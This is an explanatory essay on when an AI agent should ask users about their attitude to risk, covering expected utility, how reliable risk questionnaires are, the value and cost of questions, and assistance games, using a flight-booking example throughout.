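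If she would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar to her drops by at least that much with every $210 she gains. Once she is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 39% of what it is worth now, and once she is $21,000 richer, less than a thirteen-thousandth. Rabin proved that she would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount.

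Expected utility theory implies that people should be almost neutral about small risks. Someone with savings of $200,000 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 4 should accept a coin flip that could lose her $100 if the prize for winning is more than about $100.20. To refuse the flip when the prize is $110, she would need a γ of about 180, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) points out the key assumption, which is that she would refuse the bet across a wide range of wealth. The conclusion doesn't apply to someone who refuses it only at her present wealth. But the assumption seems reasonable, since a few thousand dollars more in the bank probably wouldn't change many people's minds about a $110 bet.

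People are cautious about small stakes, as most of Holt and Laury's participants were. Rabin suggested that the main reason is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In another reply, described by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj argue that Rabin's problem affects theories in which people care about their total wealth, but not those in which they care about income. Rejecting expected utility doesn't by itself avoid the problem, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to its rivals in general.

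The disagreement changes how much a user loses when an agent makes the wrong assumption. If the user with a γ of 4 measures everything against her $200,000, the $110 coin flip is worth $4.89 to her, and the agent should take it. If she instead gives losses twice the weight of gains, the coin flip is as bad for her as losing $22.50 for certain. According to Alsabah and colleagues, an automated adviser run by the broker Schwab uses this weighting.

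The loss from that mistake also shrinks only in proportion to the stakes, not with their square. A bet a hundredth of the size would be as bad as losing about 22 cents, which is still too little to justify a question. When tens or hundreds of dollars are at stake, as in the choice between the two fares, how the user measures a loss can determine whether a question is worth asking.

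## How far can people's answers about risk be trusted?

An agent that doesn't know how a traveller would feel about losing another $900 can ask her, but her answer could mislead it in two ways. She may have misread the question or been in an unusual mood, and might answer differently next month. She might also answer consistently but have a different kind of risk in mind. If she says she enjoys taking risks, she may be thinking of skiing and still want a refundable ticket.

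### What a fallible answer is worth

In the earlier example, an agent chose between a certain $60 and a coin flip that was worth $100 to a tolerant user and minus $40 to a cautious one. It assigned a 20% chance to the user being cautious, and a perfectly reliable answer was worth $20. Suppose instead that both kinds of user describe themselves correctly only 80% of the time.

If one in five answers is wrong, the agent will hear "cautious" 32% of the time. Half of those answers come from tolerant users who describe themselves incorrectly, so the chance that the user is cautious rises only to 50%. The coin flip is then worth $30 on average, so the agent takes the $60. The other 68% of the time, the agent hears "tolerant", the chance that the user is cautious drops to about 6%, and the coin flip is worth about $92. The average over both answers is $81.60, compared with $72 without asking. The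 question is therefore worth $9.60, less than half of what it would be worth if every answer were correct.

If people answer correctly with probability a, following the answer saves $100 when a cautious user says "cautious", which happens with probability 0.2a. It costs $40 when a tolerant user says "cautious" by mistake, which happens with probability 0.8(1 − a). The question is therefore worth 52a − 32 dollars on average, which is zero when a is about 62%. Below that, the agent should take the risk even if the user says "cautious", so asking has no value because neither answer changes what the agent does.

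An agent that overestimates the reliability of an answer can do worse than one that never asks. If people's answers are right only 55% of the time and the agent always follows them, the user loses $3.40 on average.

How accurate an answer has to be depends on what the agent already believes:

| Chance that the user is cautious | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an 80% accurate answer | Accuracy needed for any value |
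|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | nothing | 88% |
| 20% | $20 | $9.60 | 62% |
| 29% | $28.57 | $17.14 | just over 50% |
| 50% | $20 | $6 | 71% |
| 80% | $8 | nothing | 91% |

When the agent is already 95% sure that the user is risk-tolerant, an answer of "cautious" raises the probability that the user is cautious to only 17%, which isn't enough to change the agent's choice.

A question's overall accuracy can also mislead. If everyone calls themselves tolerant, the answers are right 80% of the time in this example, but the agent learns nothing from them.

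Researchers usually report correlations instead of percentages. A correlation of 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. To convert roughly from one to the other, suppose that attitudes and answers both follow bell curves, and that the agent uses a user's answer to guess whether they are in the more cautious half of the population. If the correlation between attitudes and answers is r, the agent will be right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.36 gives 62% accuracy, and 80% accuracy requires a correlation of 0.81.

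### Do people give the same answer twice?

The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 358 measures of risk attitude from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. It sorted the measures into three kinds. Some ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in an area such as health or investing. Others ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or drinking. The rest are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, that reveal an attitude through behaviour.

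Bagaïni and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between people's scores is real, rather than random error, for each kind of measure. The real share is about 61% for self-reported willingness and 60% for reported behaviour, but only 25% for the tasks. It is lower for the tasks even though most of them involve several choices, while many of the self-reports are a single question. For reported behaviour, the share varies by subject, from 91% for smoking to 18% for ethical risks. For tasks, it is 33% for those about investment and 21% for those about insurance.

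In a smaller study, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures, and 109 of them repeated the session six months later. The self-reports were again more stable than the tasks, most of which paid real money. People's scores varied about as much on the self-reports as on the tasks, so the self-reports were not stable only because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

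| Kind of measure | Real share of differences (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Agreement within the kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Agreement within the kind (Frey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness | 61% | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reported behaviour | 60% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Tasks | 25% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The last two columns give the average correlation between different measures of the same kind.

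These figures limit what an agent can learn from one measure. If 61% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people, the correlation between a person's score and their stable attitude is the square root of 0.61, or 0.78. By the conversion above, a typical self-report would place someone in the correct half of the population about 79% of the time, close to the 80% in the example. A typical task would do so about 67% of the time. Both percentages assume that the measure captures the attitude the agent needs to know.

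People's attitudes to risk also change. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the correlation between people's earlier and later answers to the same question falls as the time between them grows, and that self-reports are most stable in middle age. An agent that stores a user's answer should therefore trust it less as it ages, particularly if the user was young when they gave it.

### Do different measures agree?

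Different measures of risk tolerance correlate with each other much less than each correlates with itself over time. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all the pairs of measures they compared, and around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-reports and tasks. At that correlation, an agent that used a typical task to guess whether a person's self-report was in the top or bottom half of the population would be right about 52% of the time.

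Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason self-reports and tasks correlate so weakly. Two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing, but researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction raises the average correlation in Frey and colleagues' data from 0.06 to only about 0.11. When they corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose but the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same kind and covered the same area of life mattered more.

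Even the paid tasks give inconsistent results. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared six of them, using what appears to be the same group of 1,507 people. Nobody counted as risk-seeking in a task about pumping up a simulated balloon, but 79% did in a card game. The correlations between people's rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. The typical participant gave losses 1.64 times the weight of gains when choosing from lists of lotteries, but only 0.43 times in the card game. An agent therefore can't assume that someone's loss aversion in one setting applies in another.

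Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when asked, using different ways of thinking for different tasks. If so, a person may have no single attitude to risk for an agent to discover. Asking would partly create the preference, which is a reason to describe the actual choice in the question.

Frey and colleagues are more optimistic about self-reports. They found a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later. The factor explained differences in self-reports and reported behaviour, but almost none of the differences in behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues also cite research on impulsivity, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. For behavioural tasks the correlation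 was about 0.1. They cite this as evidence against the objection that self-reports agree with each other only because people describe themselves in the same flattering way each time.

There is also some evidence that a simple question can predict behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of 22,000 Germans, with accompanying experiments, in which people's stated willingness to take risks predicted their choices when the payoffs were real. People's answers about different areas of life, such as driving and money, correlated at about 0.5. These results are compatible with the low correlations above, because a link can be statistically solid but too weak to tell an agent much about one person.

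### Do people know what they would do with real money?

Most questions that an agent could ask in advance are hypothetical. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) tested whether people choose differently when they will actually receive the money. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone with a γ of 0 would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. More safe choices indicate a higher γ.

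Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. These are the results for people who made the choices both hypothetically and for real money:

| Prizes multiplied by | Number of people | Safe choices, hypothetical | Safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when the real prizes were raised, but raising the hypothetical prizes made little difference. Everyone faced the small prizes first, so practice might explain some of the added caution. But when the small prizes returned at the end, people made between 5.2 and 5.5 safe choices, about as many as at the start.

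The difference is large enough to affect the choice of flight. Five safe choices imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.41, while seven imply a γ between 0.68 and 0.97, and the better fare changes at a point between these two ranges. An agent that relied on hypothetical answers about large prizes could buy the wrong ticket for a typical participant. The comparison is loose, since only 37 people took part at the two largest prize levels, and participants may have measured their winnings against something other than a trip budget.

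Not everyone understates their caution, so an agent can't correct for it by adjusting every answer by the same amount. Of the 93 people who faced prizes 20 times larger, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices, and 7 were less cautious. Adjusting everyone by the average would make the agent too cautious for the last two groups, who make up more than half of the 93.

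### What kind of question should an agent ask?

Because of these problems, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to rely on hypothetical lotteries, and prefer questions about general tendencies and past behaviour. A travel assistant could ask how early the user usually gets to the airport and how often she misses flights. But people forget ordinary trips, remember bad ones too well, and like to present themselves favourably. A record of past bookings avoids the memory problem, but usually doesn't show which alternatives the traveller considered. And a person who arrives three hours early may just dislike rushing, rather than worry about missing the flight.

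If developers do ask people to choose between options, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend simple options that come from the area where the agent will work and resemble real decisions as closely as possible. VoxEU's *risk attitudes are context specific* gives researchers similar advice and adds that they should ideally use several questions, or at least two different methods, to check whether the results agree.

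An agent that is about to act can follow this advice more easily than a researcher can. When it asks the traveller whether she would pay $250 more for the refundable fare, the stakes are real because her answer determines which ticket she gets. The question also concerns the decision the agent has to make, so it doesn't matter much whether her answer predicts how she would invest her pension.

This approach is harder when the user can't easily picture the consequences. For investments, Clatterbuck and colleagues point to a Charles Schwab menu that asks people to choose between model portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, the conservative one would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A choice from a short menu gives only a rough estimate of someone's γ, but a rough estimate was enough in the portfolio model.

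### How much does it help to ask more questions?

Random errors tend to cancel out when an agent averages several answers. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts how quickly. If one question has a reliability of r, meaning the real share of the differences in people's scores, the average of k similar questions has a reliability of:

- kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

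Starting from the two averages that Bagaïni and colleagues found, the formula gives:

| Number of measures | Starting at 0.25 (typical task) | Starting at 0.61 (typical self-report) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

About five typical tasks together are as reliable as one typical self-report. For both kinds of measure, each extra one adds less reliability than the one before.

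The formula assumes that all the measures are equally good and that their errors are independent, but both assumptions can fail. A user who misunderstands what "a one-in-five chance" means will probably misunderstand it every time, so averaging won't remove the mistake. Frey and colleagues found that combining several lottery tasks into one score did little to improve its stability over six months. Repetition also can't help when the questions are about the wrong thing. Twenty questions about skiing would measure a traveller's feelings about skiing very precisely, but not their feelings about other risks.

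Suppose the agent in the coin-flip example asks three questions, each 80% accurate with independent errors, and goes with the majority. It will be right about 90% of the time, and the answers are worth $14.59 in total, compared with $9.60 for a single question. Asking five questions would raise the accuracy to 94% and add another $2.40. If answering each question is as bad for the user as losing $3, asking one question leaves a net gain of $6.60, while asking three leaves $5.59.

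### Choosing each question from the previous answers

The agent can do better by deciding after each answer whether to ask again. If the user's first answer is "tolerant", the chance that he is cautious falls to 6%, and one more answer of the same quality couldn't change the choice, so the agent can stop. If the first answer is "cautious", the chance is 50%, and a second question is worth $6. A second "cautious" settles the choice. If the second answer is "tolerant", the two answers cancel out, the chance returns to 20%, and a third question is worth $9.60.

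With a limit of three questions, an agent that follows this rule asks 1.48 questions on average and gets a value of $13.06. That is about 90% of the value of always asking three, with about half as many questions. If each question costs $3, the net gain is $8.62, more than the agent would net by always asking one question or always asking three.

An agent can also use earlier answers to decide which gamble to offer next. If people always switched just once from safe to risky on Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, an agent could start in the middle and find the switching point in at most four choices by halving the range each time. But 28 of the 212 participants went back to the safer lottery on the first list after choosing the riskier one. With the halving method, one careless answer near the start leads the agent to search the wrong part of the list, and none of the later questions can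 correct the mistake.

The remedy is for the agent to keep a probability for every possible γ and allow for errors in each answer. A surprising answer then shifts the agent's belief without ruling out any value of γ, and later answers can shift it back. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention algorithms that use earlier answers to choose the comparison that would resolve the most uncertainty about a person's preferences. They note that these methods still demand a lot from users, because greater precision takes more effort and options are harder to compare the closer they are in value.

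An agent choosing between the two fares needs less precision than that, because it only has to know whether the traveler's γ is above or below about 0.6. The sixth choice on Holt and Laury's list separates people at a γ of 0.41, and the seventh at 0.68. Someone who picks the riskier lottery in the sixth choice should get the non-refundable fare, and someone who picks the safer lottery in the seventh should get the refundable one. For anyone in between, the wrong ticket costs at most about $25. These two choices would therefore be enough if her attitude to lotteries carried over to her trip.

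It is safer to ask the traveller about the fares themselves. If she agrees to pay $250 more, the agent could then ask whether she would still pay $350 more. Her answer won't affect this booking, because she has already chosen the ticket, so the second question is useful only if the agent expects to make similar bookings for her later.

### Describing a risk attitude to an AI agent

Users can also describe their attitude to risk to a language model in their own words. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, Claude correctly predicted 71% of people's new lottery choices from such written instructions, 74% from their earlier choices, and 65% with no information.

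The people who wrote those instructions had more help than most users would. They had just made 13 choices, and could review those choices and summary figures for each lottery while they wrote. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. Ellis and Huang also excluded six people who wrote nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into the box. A user typing a quick request to a booking agent would probably give a less informative description.

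The difficulty seems to be in writing the description, since text can convey nearly as much as the choices. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a description based on each person's 13 choices. A second agent using only that description predicted 73% of that person's new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result using the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. People used words like "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people.

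The quality of the model that writes the descriptions matters too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it made correct predictions only 71% of the time using its own descriptions, compared with 74% using Claude's.

These results suggest that a language model could interview a user about risk by offering a few choices, describing the attitude they imply, and letting the user correct the description. Ellis and Huang didn't test the last step, so we don't know whether corrections would make the description better or worse.

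The model would also have to avoid leading questions. One sample question from Clatterbuck and colleagues begins "Given your preference for lower risk" and offers a longer layover with less chance of delay. A user who is told she prefers lower risk may just agree. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that language models tend to apply instructions too broadly, so a request to be cautious about restaurant bookings might affect other decisions. A model might pick up clues from ordinary conversation, for example if someone often asks about worst cases, but in 2024 Clatterbuck and colleagues knew of no research on how risk attitudes show up in natural language.

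### How much do three percentage points matter?

The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a question per person out of 13. The written instructions provided about two-thirds of the improvement over knowing nothing. Two earlier choices could work as well as the instructions, but when both choices were easy, only 68% of predictions were correct.

The match rate counts all errors equally, however much money they lose. On the hard questions, the two lotteries had similar expected values, so choosing the wrong one may have done little harm. On the easy questions, one lottery either was better in every respect or had a much higher expected value. The agent with past choices was right on 99% of these, and the agent with instructions on 95%. The second agent's extra mistakes here probably cost more than mistakes on the hard questions, though Ellis and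 Huang don't report the losses in money.

The new lotteries resembled the old ones, so the experiment also can't show that choices are better than descriptions for other kinds of decisions. Because different measures agree so poorly, the same 13 choices might be little help in predicting whether someone would buy a refundable ticket. This may also explain why Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer self-reports, which are more stable and cover more of a person's life, while Ellis and Huang favour choices, which predict well when the next decision is of the same type.

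Results varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of the participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two were equally good for the rest. The advantage of choices was larger among people who showed more Allais-type patterns. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. The gap was not significant for people with no such patterns, and the advantage of choices was about six points larger for people with all four than for people with none.

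Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Careless choosing can also produce Allais-type patterns, and would explain why both agents predicted these people less accurately. But it wouldn't obviously explain why the gap between the agents widened, since random choices are equally hard to predict from either source.

An agent can't solve the problem by letting users decide which kind of information it should use. Ellis and Huang asked people to choose between the two agents, and 82% picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Their expectations were often wrong. Among those for whom one agent was better, only 56% chose it, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

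An agent that has both a user's past choices and her written instructions still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Claude's predictions from past choices differed from its predictions from written instructions in 25% of cases. When it had both, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. A traveller with the same booking history and instructions could therefore get a different ticket depending on which model her agent runs on. A conflict is also a sign that the agent is unsure what she wants, and it could ask her about the two fares directly if they differ enough in value to her.

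## What does a question cost the user?

The examples so far used a cost of $3 or $5 per question without explaining where such a figure comes from. To answer, the user has to stop what she was doing, read the question, and work out what she thinks. Her task may stall until she replies. Each question may also make her less careful with the next one.

The user's time is the easiest cost to estimate. If she values it at $30 an hour, a question that takes her a minute costs 50 cents. Delay can cost more. If there is a 5% chance every hour that both fares to Washington will go up by $60, each hour the agent waits for her reply costs her $3 on average.

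Programming gives a rough idea of how much frequent stops slow users down. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use an automatic safety check instead complete about 25% more code changes. But the people who turned on the check may already have been more productive.

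How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it is asked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. He also timed several users and found that they wanted more time to read long messages before any offer of help, so LookOut waited longer when a message was long. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared.

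A question may harm the user more through stress than through lost time. Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found in 2008 that people finished interrupted work faster, but under more stress. An agent that measured only how long tasks took would miss the added stress.

### Which questions feel like a burden?

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of questions is a good measure of burden. Its alternative measure gives each question one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have avoided asking it. For example, the user may have already answered the question, or the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model assigns the scores.

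Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they found one conversation more tiring, it was the one with the higher cost 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their judgement 74% of the time, but question length did so only 57% of the time, not much better than chance. This evidence is limited because the annotators read transcripts with simulated users rather than answering the questions themselves. Still, it suggests that asking for an arrival date already in the traveller's calendar would annoy her more than asking a longer question that only she can answer.

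A question about risk can also be hard to answer. The traveller knows when she has to arrive, but she may never have considered how much she would pay to avoid a one-in-five chance of buying a second ticket. If people construct such preferences when asked, as Pedroni and colleagues suggest, she has to work out an answer on the spot. Rushing her would save time but might make her answer less reliable.

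### How attention wears off

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

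The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Neither fact explains the decline within a session as easily. If the same decline happens with questions about preferences, each question reduces the value of later ones. In the coin-flip example with a 20% chance of a cautious user, a string of trivial questions that lowered the accuracy of an answer from 80% to 70% would cut its value from $9.60 to $4.40.

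Even two sensible questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock herself, follow her answer, and still recommend one that misses her one-week deadline.

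The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations also matched these people's stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a better fit. Either way, the agent should count the missed errors as part of the query cost. If a booking has a 4% chance of containing a $100 mistake, and answering a question makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to catch it, the question's expected cost rises by 40 cents.

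### Choosing questions that are easy to answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. A popular method picks the question that is expected to rule out the largest share of possible preferences. If the person's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method might offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. The paper proves that this method gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

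They chose questions by information gain instead, which they wrote as a difference between two uncertainties:

- Information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own average uncertainty when answering

If the person can only guess between two options, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty are both one bit. The information gain is the difference between them, so it is zero. The best questions are therefore ones whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

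With 100 simulated people, the robots learned faster this way. The average number of wrong answers per person fell from 5.1–6.0, depending on the task, to 2.8–3.5. It fell further, to 1.1–1.7, when people could answer "about equal". The test favours the method because the simulated people made errors according to the same model that the method assumes.

Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This experiment didn't measure how quickly the robots learned, so the evidence for faster learning comes from simulations without human participants.

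An "about equal" answer would also help an agent choosing between the two fares. A traveller who can't decide probably has a γ close to 0.6, where neither ticket is much worse for her, so the agent can buy either without asking more.

Bıyık and colleagues add a rule for when to stop asking. The robot subtracts the query cost from the information gain of each possible question, and stops when the result is negative for every question. They prove that this rule is optimal. The information gained from a question can only shrink as the robot learns more, so later questions can't make up for the loss from asking one now.

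The proof doesn't apply when the agent values answers by how much they improve its choice. Suppose the agent with the coin flip is 95% sure the user is risk-tolerant. As before, one answer that is 80% accurate is worth nothing. But two "cautious" answers in a row would raise the chance that the user is cautious to 46%, and the agent would play safe. The two questions together are worth $1.68. If each cost 20 cents, an agent that looked only one question ahead would stop too early.

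### Spreading the cost over many decisions

Suppose a question costs the user $2 and the answer improves each later decision by $0.10. An agent that considers only the next decision would never ask, even though the user would break even after 20 decisions and be $8 better off after 100. A shopping agent might make 20 purchases in a month, but an agent that books four flights a year would take five years to reach 20 bookings.

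This arithmetic assumes that the answer stays useful. If there is a 2% chance after each decision that it stops applying, the expected gain takes 26 decisions to cover the question's cost, and can never exceed $5 before subtracting that cost. If the chance is 5%, the expected gain approaches $2 but never exceeds it, so the question isn't worth asking.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents that checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already told them. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 13% compared with agents that had the same limit on questions but no such check, with little loss in task performance. Without the record, checking the questions made the agents perform slightly worse for the same demand on attention. The agents with a record sometimes mistook options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. If an employer required a refundable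 ticket, a booking agent could similarly mistake that choice for evidence of the traveller's caution.

Asking several questions at once also spreads the cost of interrupting the user. If an interruption costs $1.50 and each question adds 50 cents of effort, three separate questions cost $6 and three together cost $3. But the agent then can't use the first answer to decide whether the second question is needed, and a message with several questions is harder to read. Batching works best for questions the agent would ask anyway, such as the arrival date and whether the traveller would pay $250 more for a refundable fare.

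Choosing between two concrete options also takes less effort, because the user doesn't have to describe her attitude to risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that when Claude Code stops itself, 35% of the time it does so to offer a choice between approaches.

When an action is easy to undo, the agent can often act first and invite the user to correct it. Only users who disagree then have to do much, but they need to notice what the agent did. In the same analysis, only 0.8% of actions by agents using Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easier than returning a plane ticket.

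### When a stored answer stops applying

People's risk attitudes drift, and a stored answer can become outdated suddenly if the user loses a job or has a child. An agent can rely on an answer for longer when deciding on a small purchase than on a large one. In the coin-flip example, suppose a new user has a 20% chance of being cautious. Each year there is a 10% chance that something resets a user's attitude, after which the user is as likely to be cautious as any new user. If a perfectly reliable answer was "tolerant" and asking again costs $5, the agent should ask again after about 2.7 years. If all the amounts at stake were ten times larger and asking still cost $5, it should ask again after about three months.

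If a user answers "cautious", the agent needs to check again sooner, after about 1.6 years at the original stakes. Most users in the example are tolerant, so a cautious user is more likely to become tolerant than a tolerant user is to become cautious.

Answers also lose value when the agent applies them to another area of life. In the German survey that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people's answers about different areas correlated at about 0.5. At that correlation, an answer about money would correctly predict whether someone is in the more or less risk-tolerant half of the population on health about 67% of the time. In the coin-flip example, an answer with that accuracy is worth about $2.70. Random errors in the answers may make the measured correlation somewhat lower than the true one.

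An agent also can't use a γ estimated from choices about money to work out how a patient would weigh a small chance of paralysis against years of pain. Her attitude to investment risk is at most a weak clue to which treatment she would prefer, so the agent should ask about the treatments themselves.

An agent may also apply one person's stored answer to other people. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's chat channel, saves a preference for the whole team once someone states it. This makes sense for deciding which errors the agent should investigate, but for risk tolerance it could make one cautious colleague's answer the default for everyone.

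### Who decides what the cost is?

Most methods for deciding when to ask rely on designers to set the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues' method needs this number too, although they describe it as free of tuning. In one test, a correct guess in an animal game is worth 1, a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10, and a question in either task costs 0.01. The method can use these numbers to calculate whether to ask, but it can't determine whether a patient would agree with them.

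Bıyık and colleagues set the cost of a question so that the robot would stop asking at about the point where its learning from simulated people levelled off. That point marks when questions stop being useful to the robot, which may be long after they start to annoy a person. Models of automated investment advisers also include a cost for consulting the investor.

An agent may not need an exact figure. Zhang and colleagues treat the value of a user's attention as unknown and calculate the point at which two policies are equally good. In their customer-service tests, a limit of three questions was better for users who would give up more than about two points of task performance, on a scale of 100, to avoid one unit of attention cost. The coin-flip example allows a similar calculation:

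| Query cost | Chances of a cautious user at which a perfect answer is worth the cost |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.5% to 98.75% |
| $5 | 5% to 87.5% |
| $10 | 10% to 75% |
| $20 | 20% to 50% |
| $30 | none |

If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the user is cautious, a perfect answer is worth $28. The agent should then ask at a query cost of either $0.50 or $20, so even a large error in the designer's estimate of that cost wouldn't change the decision. At 3%, a perfect answer is worth $3, and the decision depends on whether asking costs more or less than that.

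Users' behaviour gives an agent only ambiguous evidence of how much its questions burden them. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users may find the requests more burdensome, or they may trust the agent more. They also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

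The agent could also let users decide when it should ask. LookOut, for example, let them change its default values or set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. A booking agent might ask the traveller once how much money has to be at stake before it checks with her. The relevant amount is how much worse off the wrong ticket would make her, which can be as little as $12 on a $900 fare, but she would probably think of the whole fare.

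## How do assistance games decide between asking and acting?

An assistance game treats questions, answers, bookings and complaints as moves in a single game between the user and the agent, whereas the calculations so far treat a question as a separate step before the agent acts. Both players receive the same score, which depends on how well things turn out for the user, but at the start only the user knows what she wants. The agent asks whenever asking raises the expected score, so it needs no separate rule about when to ask.

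### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the game from these parts:

- a set of states, such as which fares are on sale and which ticket the traveller holds
- a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the present one and what both players do
- a hidden goal θ, which the user knows and the agent doesn't
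- a reward, which is a number that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ
- the probability of each possible starting state and goal, which both players know

The user and the agent try to maximise the same expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This gives the user a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add either goal.

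An ordinary action can also tell a robot what a person prefers. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if only her own items counted. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. In the best solution, she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

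A traveller might do the same if she knows that the agent learns from her bookings. She could buy a refundable fare for a trip that hardly needs one, just to show the agent that she prefers to avoid risk. An agent that treated this as an ordinary purchase would overestimate her caution.

### Planning around a model of the user

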